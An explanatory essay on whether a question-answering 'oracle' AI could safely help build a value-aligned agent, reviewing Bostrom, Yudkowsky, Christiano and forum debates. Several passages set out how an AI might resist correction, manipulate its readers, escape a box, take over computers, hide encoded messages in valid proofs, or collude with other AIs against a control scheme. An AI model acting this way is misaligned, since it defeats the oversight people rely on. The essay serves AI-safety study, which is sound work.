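# Oracle AI and Friendly AI: can a question-answering system safely help build a value-aligned agent?

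## The proposal and the five conditions it must meet

In the literature on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), an oracle is a system of human-level ability or beyond that is meant to affect the world only through its answers to questions. A Friendly AI is an autonomous AI agent that reliably acts on human values; later writers mostly say "aligned AI". Since the 2000s, several writers have proposed the stepping-stone plan, which is to build an oracle first and then use its answers to build a Friendly AI. The plan appeals to people because a machine that only answers questions seems easier to specify and contain than one that acts in the world on everybody's behalf. Critics reply that such an oracle would already need human values, or could not state them for its users, or would bring dangers its builders had not foreseen.

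The encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a web forum that has hosted much of the argument, calls the oracle a "regularly proposed solution" to the problem of developing Friendly AI and credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), an academic paper on how to control an oracle, defines it as "an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions" and warns that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

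### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compared the oracle with two other kinds of AI, the genie and the sovereign. Grace (2014) summarised his definitions in *Superintelligence 15*, a chapter guide for an online reading group. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may lie far in the future. One of Grace's readers suggested everyday counterparts: a pocket calculator (Bostrom's own example) or a search engine for the oracle, an industrial robot for the genie, and a self-driving car or an automated trading system for the sovereign. These machines fit the definitions but fall far short of the general ability that the debate assumes. Grace pointed out that, despite the grand name, an AI that held an office job and never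 took over anything would count as a sovereign.

The three kinds differ much more in how people control them than in what they can ultimately bring about. If someone asks an oracle for detailed instructions and follows them exactly, the outcome is roughly what a genie would have produced. A genie ordered to answer questions is, in practice, an oracle. So Bostrom thought it less obvious than it seems which kind is safest.

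The term "Friendly AI" comes from *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a book-length design study by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He applied it to systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals, and meant by it that their actions benefit people and do not harm them. For example, a perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars down whichever side of the road minimised accidents, without needing explicit orders for every situation. Yudkowsky also ruled out any solution that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody can constrain an AI by force. The term therefore describes an AI's values, and confining a dangerous AI does not make it Friendly, even if the confinement works.

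An oracle can be agentic, meaning that it chooses its outputs for their effects on the world, or non-agentic. A chess program is agentic in this sense because it picks moves that lead towards a win. A thermometer is non-agentic because its reading does not depend on what the reader will do about it. Bostrom allowed for both an agent that acts only through its answers and a "tool", which is software with no goal of its own. An oracle can also be boxed, meaning that its operators keep it apart from the world except for a narrow channel for questions and answers. Engineers can box a genie or a sovereign too, and an unboxed AI is still an oracle if it is designed only to answer questions.

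### Why human values are hard to write down

Value specification means stating human values, or a procedure that finds them, precisely enough for an AI to act on. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compared the task to drafting laws. Nobody can list every case in advance, so statutes have loopholes, and people with something to gain work hard to follow the letter of the law while violating its spirit. People who write short definitions also mentally fill in what is missing without noticing. Yudkowsky offered "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" as a summary of Friendliness, but added that it would make sense to his fellow humans and not to a young AI. He also discussed the stock case of an AI that is ordered to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the solar system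 into computing hardware, killing everyone in the process. Listeners recognise this as unfriendly by using knowledge that the order left out. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, gave cruder examples. An AI that learns to produce smiles might wire people's faces into smiling, and one that maximises happiness might manufacture huge numbers of tiny agents with happiness counters set high.

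A weak agent with a slightly wrong goal does a little damage, and its owner corrects it. A capable agent with the same flaw may be more dangerous for two reasons. First, an agent searches for the plan that scores best by its stated goal, and the more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to find one that scores well because of the flaw. Bengio and colleagues connected this to Goodhart's law, which says that optimising hard for an imperfect measure can ruin the thing being measured. Second, an agent can reach nearly any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so an agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to stop its owner from correcting it. Bengio and colleagues considered such subgoals likely whatever the initial goal, but they called the probability of a catastrophe unknown and based their case for caution on how severe one would be.

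### The stepping-stone plan

Bostrom (2005) gave an early statement of the plan in *Re: Passive AI*, a December 2005 message to the SL4 mailing list. He was replying to Michael Wilson, who had described the oracle as Bostrom's preferred option. Bostrom wrote that "preferred" might be too strong, since he had no settled opinion. The rival approach at the time, Yudkowsky's, was to give an AI the goal of working out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster, and have it remake the world accordingly. Bostrom thought an oracle's goal seemed easier to specify. The goal he sketched, which did not refer to good or bad, was roughly to find the most accurate answer possible within five seconds, using specified circuits and sources of information, and print it on ten pages.

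If the designers could also find safe rules to prevent what Bostrom called crude failures, such as converting the universe into computer hardware, they could ask the oracle how best to proceed with more ambitious AI. Or they could ask it only for cancer drugs. Bostrom valued being able to get a superintelligence's predictions about the effects of various actions before anyone launched a world-transforming system.

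Wilson had studied ways to build an oracle and thought it looked much easier than any of Yudkowsky's proposals. But he called an oracle "tremendously dangerous" and thought it hopelessly naive to make one available to the public, or even to experts at large, because some fool would soon ask it how to build an AI for his personal ends. If careful researchers used it in secret, he expected it to lower the risk of a Friendly AI project. Bostrom replied that any group that controls the first general AI might be the wrong group, whatever it builds, so an oracle should be compared with what the group would do without one. Much of the later discussion used this comparison. Without an oracle, an unwise questioner would presumably build an unsafe agent directly. Bostrom also guessed that it would be easier to talk people into asking a few wise questions first than into building a Friendly AI.

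The plan has reappeared in later work. Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic system and list three uses for it, one of which is helping researchers build even smarter AI more safely.

### The five conditions

For the plan to succeed, five things have to be true:

1. Engineers can build the oracle without first solving value specification.
2. The oracle stays safe while people question it.
3. There is a question whose answer would help to build a Friendly AI.
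4. People can check the answer.
5. There is time to use the answer before someone builds a dangerous agent.

In a hypothetical laboratory that follows Bostrom's sketch, the oracle sits in a sealed room with a copy of the world's scientific literature and no network connection. Staff type in questions, and the oracle prints at most ten pages. They plan to ask it to design a Friendly AI.

The staff's first difficulty arises before anyone asks the oracle a question. They have to give it the goal of answering accurately, and accuracy at least concerns facts. But they must also rule out unwanted ways of becoming more accurate, such as taking over other people's computers to think harder. If a short list of prohibitions is enough, condition 1 holds. If the list keeps growing until it amounts to a full account of what people care about, the staff have finished the work they wanted the oracle to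 do, and could build the Friendly AI without it. The LessWrong entry takes the second view of any oracle that is a goal-directed agent. It argues that such an agent can affect the world deeply even through a narrow channel, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones. The entry calls this kind of problem "FAI-complete", meaning that solving it would already require solving Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008, and defenders of the plan have contested the point ever since.

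The sealed room addresses the more obvious danger, that the machine acts directly on its surroundings, but gives less protection against its influence on the people who read its answers. In the Oxford Martin School interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom observed that a superintelligence with no physical means of its own might manipulate people into doing its bidding or giving it such means. Ten pages are enough for a persuasive argument that the machine would produce better designs with a network connection, or for a blueprint with one component whose purpose nobody on the staff understands. Wilson had argued that asking an oracle for any plan of action lets it optimise the world through the questioner. A staff member could also misuse an oracle that works perfectly by asking it a question of his own, which is why Bostrom wanted limits on who may ask.

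The laboratory can tighten its precautions. Besides boxing, AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* describes "stunting", which limits an AI's abilities, for instance by restricting its access to information, and "domesticity", which gives an AI goals that limit the range of things it tries to interfere with. Stunting an oracle by withholding all information about people would make it less able to manipulate them, but also less able to design an agent that acts on their values.

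If the staff ask the oracle to "design an agent that acts on human values," they leave it to decide what "human values" means, and one of Grace's readers complained that the phrase passes over vast cultural and ideological differences. They could ask narrower questions, such as whether a theorem is true, what a program would do in its first hour, or which of three designs would fail soonest. The answers depend far less on anybody's values, but they leave more of the design to the laboratory. Condition 3 requires a question between these extremes, one that the oracle can answer without a prior account of human values and that still moves the project forward. It also requires that the staff be able to follow the answer, because a correct mathematical design that no one at the laboratory understands would not help them.

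An answer is checkable if people can establish that it is correct without trusting the system that gave it. If the oracle claims that two large numbers multiply to a third, anyone can do the multiplication. A Friendly AI design is harder to check, because people would have to predict how an agent will behave for decades, in situations that have not arisen yet. The staff could build a small version and watch it, but Bengio and colleagues warn of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour throughout training and testing but different behaviour once it is in use. The staff could also ask the oracle to describe the future that its design would lead to, but Grace saw a difficulty with this in the case of a genie that previews its actions. Any description would leave out most of the future, so people would notice a subtle flaw only if the system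 pointed it out, and a system that is mistaken about their values could not tell which details to mention. The staff may get further by checking parts of the answer than the whole, for example a proof that they can verify line by line.

Meeting the other conditions takes time, which condition 5 has to supply, and the laboratory may have competitors. A commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* objected that an AI which only gives advice is slow because it keeps humans in the loop, and that its owners would probably be overrun by an army of robots that someone else had built using a different strategy. Another reader answered that if researchers can cooperate on Friendly AI, they can also agree to build only oracles, and that if they can't cooperate, Friendly AI is doomed anyway. That answer depends on an agreement that covers every capable group. Without one, a year of checking is a small risk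 if the nearest competitor is ten years behind, but a competitor one month behind could overtake the laboratory in that time. The laboratory's own success could also shorten its lead. In Grace's summary of Bostrom, anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI too, and an engineer who leaves the laboratory takes that ability along.

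## 2008: the argument that a question-answerer needs goals and values

By 2008 people had proposed the oracle so often that Yudkowsky spoke of them reinventing it. He replied to them all in *Dreams of Friendliness*, published on 31 August 2008. The essay is part of a series against a loose way of reasoning about AI, in which someone notes that happy people smile, plans to reward an AI for smiles, and concludes that the AI will make people happy. According to Yudkowsky, the typical proposer says that an AI that only answers questions would need no goals, and so would not have to be Friendly.

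Yudkowsky did not separate his objections, but they are easier to judge individually because they rest on different premises and some are much stronger than others. All of them concern condition 1, that engineers can build the oracle without first solving value specification.

### The optimisation argument

This argument has four steps:

1. Almost every possible output is a wrong or meaningless answer, and almost every arrangement of a computer's memory produces no intelligence.
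2. A machine that reliably gives superintelligent answers must therefore contain a process that steers towards a tiny set of good outcomes. Yudkowsky called this optimisation, and measured its power by how small a target the process can hit in a large space of possibilities.
3. The process will have subgoals, such as choosing efficient methods, gathering information and improving its own code.
4. A powerful optimiser that does not share human values is dangerous, even if its final goal is only to answer questions.

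The first two steps are hard to dispute. With 30 possible characters, a 2,000-character page can hold about 10^2954 different texts. Even if a trillion trillion of them were acceptable answers, a program that printed pages at random would practically never produce one. Yudkowsky thought people overlook the search for an acceptable answer because they base their idea of the machine on their own experience. Someone who tells a stranger that it is 7:30 does not feel she is pursuing a goal, but she wanted to answer, and she could only because she had bought a watch and learned as an infant to turn her head.

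Yudkowsky supported the fourth step with the example of natural selection, which optimised humans only to replicate themselves. They nevertheless developed drives of their own and altered much of the Earth's land area. He also imagined an oracle whose goal is to give fast answers that use few resources, and which fills the universe with tiny users asking tiny questions. The LessWrong entry adds that an oracle could end up like the AI ordered to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, since more computing hardware would also help it form correct beliefs.

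Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, challenged the third step in the comments. He imagined a system that uses data to update one huge probability distribution and then halts. Users then consult the distribution, for example to see how likely one event is given another. He compared the system to GZIP, a common file-compression program, running on an absurdly large computer, since compressing data well amounts to predicting it. GZIP looks for a short encoding of a file without ever trying to obtain a bigger disk. Legg expected the danger to come from people, who might realise that the machine would predict better if they let it collect its own data.

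Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligent predictor would have to infer programs that describe its surroundings, and run them. If a user asked what a typical unfriendly AI would do, the predictor might end up running one inside its model of the world, confined by barriers that fallible humans had designed. Its search for better compression might also turn up an algorithm that predicts well because it contains a self-improving AI, or because it has escaped through an internet connection and taken over other machines. But a later commenter expected that a theorem prover searching for provably efficient compression programs would never create an AI that takes over the internet, because such a search can reason about programs without running them.

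Legg accepted that running arbitrary code could be a problem, but he was thinking of something more limited, such as an advanced form of context tree weighting, a statistical method that predicts the next symbol in a sequence from the symbols just before it. Yudkowsky asked whether this machine could infer Newton's laws, and did not count it as an oracle if it could not. Legg thought that the plain version could not, but that a version with other statistical techniques might approximate the effect of the laws in its forecasts. He suggested using the machine to predict financial markets.

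Legg's limited machine may well be safe, but a program that forecasts share prices and cannot work out Newton's laws would be little help in designing a Friendly AI. Still, he had found a gap in the argument, because a program can search very hard among possible outputs without ever considering actions in the world, such as taking over a second computer. A commenter called Vladimir, who had argued against Legg, guessed that a system might become invasive once it models its own hardware and its environment as parts of one computation, because using outside matter is then just another way to compute. Legg found this plausible and worried that the line between invasive and non-invasive systems might be very thin.

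Another commenter objected to the word "subgoal", arguing that a capable system has subtasks, and has subgoals only if somebody built it to have goals. A kettle boils water because it can do nothing else, and Google's search engine, though far more complex, isn't a general problem-solver restricted to searching either. An outside observer can't always tell a purpose-built machine from a general one with a narrow goal, but only the general one could generate dangerous subgoals. The commenter added that much ordinary software is non-agentic by default. For example, a spreadsheet does nothing until someone types into it.

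The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) published a conversation in which its co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, made a similar case to Jaan Tallinn, a donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Karnofsky said that if engineers can design a computer to calculate the results of different actions, they can design it to report those results and let people act. In his later definitions, quoted in *Tools versus agents*, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool describes it to a user, along with its likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives. His example, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise.

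Yudkowsky was not persuaded, and in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* he classed such tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". In *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"*, the writer expected that a tool designed by Marcus Hutter would kill him just as Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, would. He reasoned that "tool" and "oracle" sound safe in English, but that the correct mathematics is little easier to find. He allowed that there may be some difference in safety.

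The subtask reply does block the step from "this machine searches hard" to "this machine will try to acquire resources", because plenty of existing software does the first without the second. But none of that software can invent a new kind of AI, and a system that could would presumably understand computers well enough to see how more of them would help. The optimisation argument doesn't settle whether the system would act on that understanding, which would depend on how engineers had built it. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI (2025) is a later attempt to build a capable system that has the understanding but no goals of its own.

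Yudkowsky also pointed out that an oracle with a subgoal of self-improvement might rewrite itself a billion times in a row, and would still have to be a mere question-answerer at the end. If each rewrite independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the oracle's goal, the goal would have only about a 37% chance of surviving them all. Builders can avoid this problem by forbidding the oracle to modify itself, as in Karnofsky's tool, but then people have to make the improvements.

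### The no-effects argument

Builders who accept that their oracle has a goal might try to make the goal harmless by forbidding the oracle to affect the world except through its answers, with an infinite penalty for any breach. Yudkowsky had heard people propose this, and he objected that the machine would break the rule whatever it did, because a running computer physically affects its surroundings. It moves electrons, and the gravity of its spinning hard drive shifts objects outside the room by perhaps the width of a neutron. Gravity is very hard to shield against, and chaotic systems such as the weather can amplify a tiny disturbance into a large one.

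An infinite penalty for something unavoidable leaves the machine with no basis for choosing. If an option has probability p of causing a forbidden effect and is otherwise worth V, its expected value is

p × (−∞) + (1 − p) × V = −∞

for every p above zero. An option with p = 0.9 comes out exactly equal to one with p = 10^−30. The goal ranks nothing above anything else, so it does not determine how the machine behaves.

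This refutes the literal proposal, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version. A finite penalty would let the machine rank its options again. With a penalty of 1,000 points, the riskier option above loses 900 and the safer one loses practically nothing. Builders could also penalise only large effects, or only those the machine can predict, so that it would not be penalised for a hurricane that no one could have traced to its hard drive. But to penalise only large effects, they need a measure of size. If they count the atoms that move, a landslide in an empty desert scores worse than a murder. A measure that ranked the murder as worse would have to include some information about what people care about, though perhaps much less than a full account of human values.

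The exception for answers creates another problem, because it permits any effect the oracle has through a reader. One commenter imagined a farmer who asks how to harvest grain more efficiently. The oracle tells him to build a robot and supplies its program. Once he runs the program, the oracle's code is acting in the world. The builders could ban all questions that involve computers, but the commenter expected that such an oracle could answer questions about less and less of the world.

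This argument does not refute Bostrom's 2005 sketch, because the sketch lists the circuits and sources the machine may use and does not require zero effects.

### "The way the programmers meant it"

Any such list has to say what counts as "these circuits", "a question" or "the programmers". Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence may not interpret these words as people do. People divide the world into objects and events that suit human minds, but physics contains no fundamental object called a programmer's question. A superintelligence may divide the world differently. It might track every biological cell in the solar system, or discover parts of reality that nobody knew existed. An instruction built from human categories therefore will not automatically mean to the machine what the programmers intended. The hardest phrase is "the way the programmers meant them", which Yudkowsky said is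 not a natural category.

He illustrated the danger with a person who wants to reward an AI for human smiles and is indignant at the idea that it might mistake a microscopic smiley face for a real one. The distinction is obvious to that person, but not to the AI unless someone has managed to put it into the AI's goal.

Yudkowsky concluded from this that giving an oracle the intended goal is "a big nontrivial Friendly AI problem". He said he was not claiming that nobody could build one.

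The argument supports that claim, but it doesn't show that the category is impossible to capture. "Cat" and "grammatical sentence" are missing from fundamental physics too, yet programs can learn to recognise both from examples. Learned categories tend to be least reliable in unusual cases, and a powerful search for high-scoring outcomes can find those cases, such as the microscopic smile. So the risk depends on how hard the oracle searches and whether its goal rewards finding borderline cases.

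How people phrase their questions also matters. A commenter called Peter asked whether Bostrom's oracle would take questions in English or in a language as precise as computer software, and whether its owners would restrict what people may ask. He saw a range of possible machines, from ordinary software-verification tools to the oracle in the essay, and complained that Yudkowsky had not evaluated the best version. If a user asks whether a string of symbols is a valid proof under stated rules, the machine does not have to infer what she meant, but she has the difficult task of expressing her question in symbols. People can do this for some questions in mathematics and engineering, but they do not know how to do it for "a good future".

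### The FAI-complete argument

The best-known argument concerns the question "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if solving it would require a machine with general human-level intelligence. By analogy, Yudkowsky said that any oracle that can accept this question in English must be FAI-complete. To answer correctly, the oracle must know what "right" refers to and express it as a working program, which is the task its builders had hoped to avoid. He asked why anyone would keep human questioners if the oracle already knows what they should ask. He thought that clever schemes for getting an AI to do the work usually hide the original problem in their second step.

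The conclusion is trivially true in one sense, because anyone who owned such an oracle could type in the question, run the code it returned, and have a Friendly AI. But the same reasoning applies to every hard question. An oracle that can settle the Riemann Hypothesis contains, in effect, a solution to it, and its builders need not have found that solution themselves. People want an oracle because it would work out things they don't know.

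To defeat the stepping-stone plan, Yudkowsky therefore needs the further premise that an oracle can't work out what "right" means unless its builders have already specified it. The argument about the programmers' meaning gives this premise some support. Mathematicians have defined the Riemann Hypothesis exactly, so a machine can search for a proof without consulting anyone's intentions. Nobody has defined "the right thing" exactly, and an oracle with a slightly wrong idea of it would return code for a slightly wrong agent. But the essay does not rule out that an oracle could learn what people mean by "right" as a fact about people, much as a historian can learn a dead culture's idea of honour without sharing it. Yudkowsky did ask whether the oracle would care about the consequences of its answers and warn users who were about to lose something of value, and knowing what people mean by "right"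 does not guarantee that it would.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could build an oracle that helps with Friendly AI but isn't one itself. He argued that the oracle would have to get closer to the correct design than its makers can, but without reaching it, or it would already be a Friendly AI. He compared this to building a machine that finds a needle in a haystack, then drops it and heads the other way. He thought it much more likely that the machine would miss the needle or keep hold of it.

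The needle comparison assumes that people want the whole design from the oracle. Suppose instead that a laboratory has written its own design and a proof that the agent will never alter its goals, and asks the oracle to find an error in the proof. The oracle might point to line 212, where the proof assumes that the agent has only one copy of its program, and describe a sequence of steps in which a second copy changes its goals. It can find this error without knowing anything about human values, and the staff can check it by following the steps. The advice that Bostrom hoped for in 2005 could take this form. LessWrong's entry, which follows a taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, likewise calls an oracle that says what people ought to do FAI-complete, but does not say this about one that only predicts data.

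The FAI-complete argument does not apply to narrow requests like the one about line 212, but it does apply to the vaguer question of whether anything is wrong with the design. If the design correctly implements a goal that would make people miserable, the proof is valid, and a machine can count the goal as an error only if it has criteria for what makes a goal bad. Narrow questions can therefore help a laboratory build the agent it has described, but the laboratory must still work out for itself what the agent should value. Narrow questions also do not answer the optimisation argument, because a machine may still have to search very hard to find flaws that no human can find.

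### A Friendly Oracle that reviews the plans

One commenter proposed a similar use for an oracle that is itself Friendly. The commenter wrote that the only reason to build one would be to immediately ask it to review the plans for a full Friendly AI, correct them, and explain features the designers had not noticed. A bug that would be catastrophic in an agent might be survivable in an oracle, which could then report the bug to its makers.

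Yudkowsky took the idea of a Friendly oracle seriously, partly out of respect for Bostrom, and about once a year he reconsidered how much safety an oracle would add. But he insisted on the name "Friendly Oracle AI", because its builders would skip none of the theoretical work, the proofs, or the AI's understanding of "should". In his reply to Peter, he described the best possible version. Its builders have guaranteed that it improves itself safely and have taught it what "should" means. It checks the distant effects of its own answers, and it can refuse to answer. Refusing would address another commenter's worry that someone might ask how to take over the world and get instructions that work.

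Another reader had asked whether making the first Friendly AI an oracle would be like adding two bits of safety to the fifty that the theory already provides. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits reduce it to about one in 10^15, and two more divide that by four. An oracle would hardly be worth the delay on those figures, but nobody had a theory that provided fifty bits. A later commenter reached the opposite conclusion from Yudkowsky's view that a small mistake can turn a Friendly AI into a dangerous one. The commenter argued that people don't get complex projects right every time, so a full-strength AI is unsafe if its safety depends on its builders making no mistakes.

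How much a review would help depends on which mistakes the oracle shares with the design it examines. An oracle can catch a mistyped limit in the agent's code if it doesn't have the same error, but it will approve a plan based on a misunderstanding of human values that the team built into both machines. The stepping-stone plan also requires the oracle to help find the theory of Friendly AI. The team must finish that theory before it can build a Friendly Oracle, so the oracle could serve only as a last check on it.

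## 2010 and 2011: proofs from an untrusted oracle, and the risk of unknown unknowns

Yudkowsky's Friendly Oracle would need a finished theory of Friendly AI before anyone could switch it on. In December 2010 Paul Christiano, who later became an AI alignment researcher, published two posts on LessWrong asking what people could get from an oracle that is not Friendly. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) he imagined that someone has the design for a self-improving AI called Hal. Hal is probably indifferent to people and might well destroy the universe if told to make a Friendly AI, but it is clever enough to design one. Christiano proposed to pass whatever design Hal produced to an automatic checker, which would accept it only if it belonged to a class of programs that people know how to verify as friendly. Encryption would seal Hal off while it ran, which is much stronger containment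 than the test enclosures that failed in 2026.

This proposal relies less on condition 1 and more on condition 4. The builders do not have to give the oracle human values, or even the goal of answering honestly, if they can check what it produces. Christiano conceded in an edit that certifying friendliness is "probably incredibly difficult", but he thought it was likely to be significantly easier than finding a Friendly AI. He added that people could use the same method for less ambitious requests, ideally problems with a single, verifiable answer. If a problem has several correct answers, the AI gains some influence by choosing which one to give.

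### Checking and finding

Suppose a puzzle starts at 1, allows two moves (doubling the number or adding 3), and asks for a route to 100. One solution is 1, 2, 4, 8, 11, 22, 25, 50, 100. Anyone can check it with eight small sums, without knowing who found it or why. Someone searching for a solution by trying every sequence of eight moves would have 256 sequences to try. If the solution took 80 moves, the check would take 80 sums, but there would be about 10^24 sequences to try. A clever solver can avoid most of that work if she discovers that she can work backwards from the target, but nobody needs to know this method to check her answer.

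A formal proof has the same structure. Each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, so a simple program can check the proof line by line. A commenter on Christiano's second post pointed out that checking a proof of n binary digits takes time roughly proportional to n, while an exhaustive search for one takes time proportional to n × 2^n. For n = 100, checking takes 100 steps and searching takes about 10^32. Nobody has proved that finding a proof must always be harder than checking it, but mathematicians' experience suggests that it often is. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians are still looking for a proof.

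An oracle could therefore do the difficult work of finding a proof while people control the easier work of checking it. The oracle's motives don't affect whether the proof is valid.

### A valid proof can still do harm

Christiano's second post, *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (20 December 2010), replaced Hal with a genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter. If the filter lets through any valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the proof might also contain an encoded threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence. Similarly, a program that correctly predicts the motion of galaxies might also be a destructive AI.

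The danger comes from the genie's freedom to choose among valid answers. If a proof has 40 places where two ways of writing a line are equally correct, the genie can choose among about a trillion versions, which is enough to encode a short word. A long proof can encode a much longer message.

Christiano tried to remove this freedom by having the filter report only whether a genie had supplied a valid proof. The owner asks a fresh genie for a one-digit proof, another for a two-digit proof, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks whether any proof of that length begins with 0, and determines the remaining digits the same way. This produces the first proof, in alphabetical order, among the shortest that the genies could find, and no single genie picks it. The basic method takes about two questions per digit. Christiano thought a more sophisticated version could extract a trillion-digit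 proof with about 80 questions.

To give the genies a reason to cooperate, Christiano would free any genie that produced a proof and destroy any that did not. He assumed that each genie would care more about its own fate than about harming humanity. Several readers thought the genies might cooperate with each other instead. A genie could withhold a short proof and accept destruction so that a later genie could supply a longer proof with instructions for building an AI that served them all. They would not need to communicate if each could predict what the others would do.

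Christiano replied that the AI could have a simple goal, such as getting people to press a reward button before a punishment button. But a reader pointed out that the AI would have to keep this goal while it rewrote itself, and that ensuring this might be the hardest part of building a Friendly AI. After comments by Wei Dai and a reader called cousin_it, Christiano added a note saying his scheme "doesn't work at all".

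The scheme failed because of its incentives, so its failure does not affect the simpler idea of checking a proof. A proof that passes the check is still valid. But people who read it, or run a program that comes with it, also receive whatever else its author included. Christiano did not think boxing an AI was a good idea. He studied it partly because people might be able to build an unfriendly AI before a Friendly one.

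### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky replied to the first post that the plan would be useful only if three things were true. People would have to be able to prove that a mind is Friendly even though a hostile superintelligence built it, be able to build that superintelligence, and be unable to build a Friendly AI directly. He gave this combination a very low probability.

The proof techniques he had in mind start with a fairly stupid program written by people with good intentions and show that those intentions survive a billion self-modifications. They would not work on a finished mind from a hostile source, which he expected to require considerably stronger techniques.

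Christiano answered that he thought people were very unlikely to be able to build a Friendly AI before a hostile one. He added that he and Yudkowsky could both be right, "and then we are in trouble". If people can build a hostile AI but not a Friendly one, Yudkowsky's combination can be improbable only because they cannot verify what the hostile AI gives them. A laboratory in that position would have a powerful oracle but no safe way to use its design for a Friendly AI.

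One reader supported Yudkowsky by comparing the plan to making space suits for horses. Nobody made them, because by the time engineers could reach the moon, they could also build electric rovers. The reader argued that people who understood friendliness well enough to verify it, and intelligence well enough to build a superintelligence, should likewise find it easy to combine the two. A critic replied that Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that a theory good enough to build an AI could be very far from a theory good enough to build a Friendly one. The critic said a verifier would be valuable in the time between the two theories, unless verifying a design is as hard as inventing it, and asked for an argument that it is.

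A reader called D_Alex listed the plan's assumptions, including "b", that verifying a proof of friendliness is easier than producing it. Someone replied "B is false" and tried to explain why, but gave up because the explanation was getting too long. Christiano was surprised, since both mathematical theory and history seemed to him to support b.

Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much it would help to have the AI write the proof. People would not have to work out for themselves whether an unfamiliar program was friendly. The AI would have to supply both the program and the proof, and if it didn't, they would discard its output. This reduces the need for people to be good at finding proofs, but they still have to state what they want the AI to prove.

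D_Alex asked whether the objection would still hold if the first AI's intentions were unknown rather than hostile. Someone answered that AIs with unknown motives are hostile in practice, because many different goals lead to behaviour dangerous to people. D_Alex explained that he meant an AI whose builders had tried to make it friendly but had not yet proved they had succeeded. Another reader suggested an 80% chance of success as an example.

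Suppose, for illustration, that the AI has an 80% chance of being friendly. The checker passes every design from a friendly AI, and mistakenly passes one in a hundred from an unfriendly AI. A design that passes would then have about a 0.25% chance of having come from an unfriendly AI. But if an unfriendly AI can fool the checker every time, the chance is 20%, the same as before the check.

Readers therefore worried more about false acceptances than false rejections. Rejecting many good designs only wastes time, but accepting a single bad one could be disastrous, because a superintelligence would be looking for that design. One reader suggested using several checkers. If two checkers each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw that the AI can exploit, and the flaws are independent, the AI has only a 25% chance of being able to fool both. Another reader could not see how anyone would establish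 that the flaws were independent.

### What a proof of friendliness would have to define

Christiano thought the main question was whether people had a formal language for describing friendliness. He admitted that creating one might be as hard as the original problem. One sceptical reader argued that the difficulty lay in choosing the axioms rather than proving the theorems.

To state the theorem that a program is friendly, the hypothetical laboratory from the first section would need a mathematical description of the program, its hardware, and how its actions affect the world. It would also need to define which effects are acceptable. If the program can rewrite itself, the theorem would have to cover every later version too.

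Suppose the staff choose the theorem "this agent never takes an action that it expects to kill anyone". They must first define "anyone", "kill" and "expects" in the checker's language. The oracle could then give them an agent that keeps the population permanently sedated, along with a valid proof that it meets their definitions. If they add a rule against sedation, the oracle can look for another gap, and they again face the growing list of prohibitions that threatened condition 1.

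Christiano pointed out that any theory of friendliness should make it possible to prove that at least some programs are friendly. On Yudkowsky's approach, the proof might show that a new program was derived from a known friendly one through a series of changes that each preserve friendliness. If the laboratory had a friendly program that was too slow to use, an oracle might find a sequence of 10,000 changes that made it a million times faster, and the checker could confirm that each change preserved friendliness. But the laboratory would first need a program it knew to be friendly.

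Another suggestion was to give the oracle only those parts of the problem for which people have a secure proof procedure, though one reader expected such parts to be rare. Someone else proposed asking for a textbook on the theory of Friendly AI, with exercises, so that a team could learn to build the AI themselves. Christiano feared this would give an untrusted AI a powerful way to influence people. A reader added that the textbook's theory might have a gap hidden by brilliant hand-waving. A textbook also has no formal proof for a machine to check, and neither does most of the alignment research that people later asked AI systems to do.

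### Is an oracle worth the risk?

In 2011 LessWrong contributors debated whether an oracle would be worth building even if it looked safe. One doubted that an AI needs a full account of human values to do a limited job. He thought "prove the Riemann Hypothesis and stay in your box" looked easier to formalise than "do what humanity would want".

An opponent replied that an AI which merely avoids killing people is not enough, because it does nothing to stop someone else from building a dangerous AI. A Friendly AI, he argued, could be trusted to shape the future on its own. Any oracle also carries the risk of unknown unknowns, which are failures its designers have not thought of and so cannot guard against one by one. He concluded that an oracle was probably a bad idea even if it appeared to be provably safe, while the benefit of a Friendly AI was large enough to justify its risk.

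The answer was that an oracle offers the same benefit if people use it as a stepping stone to a Friendly AI. The oracle might also reduce the risk of the later project by an unknown amount. Another contributor observed that unknown unknowns should threaten a Friendly AI at least as much, since it is the more complex project.

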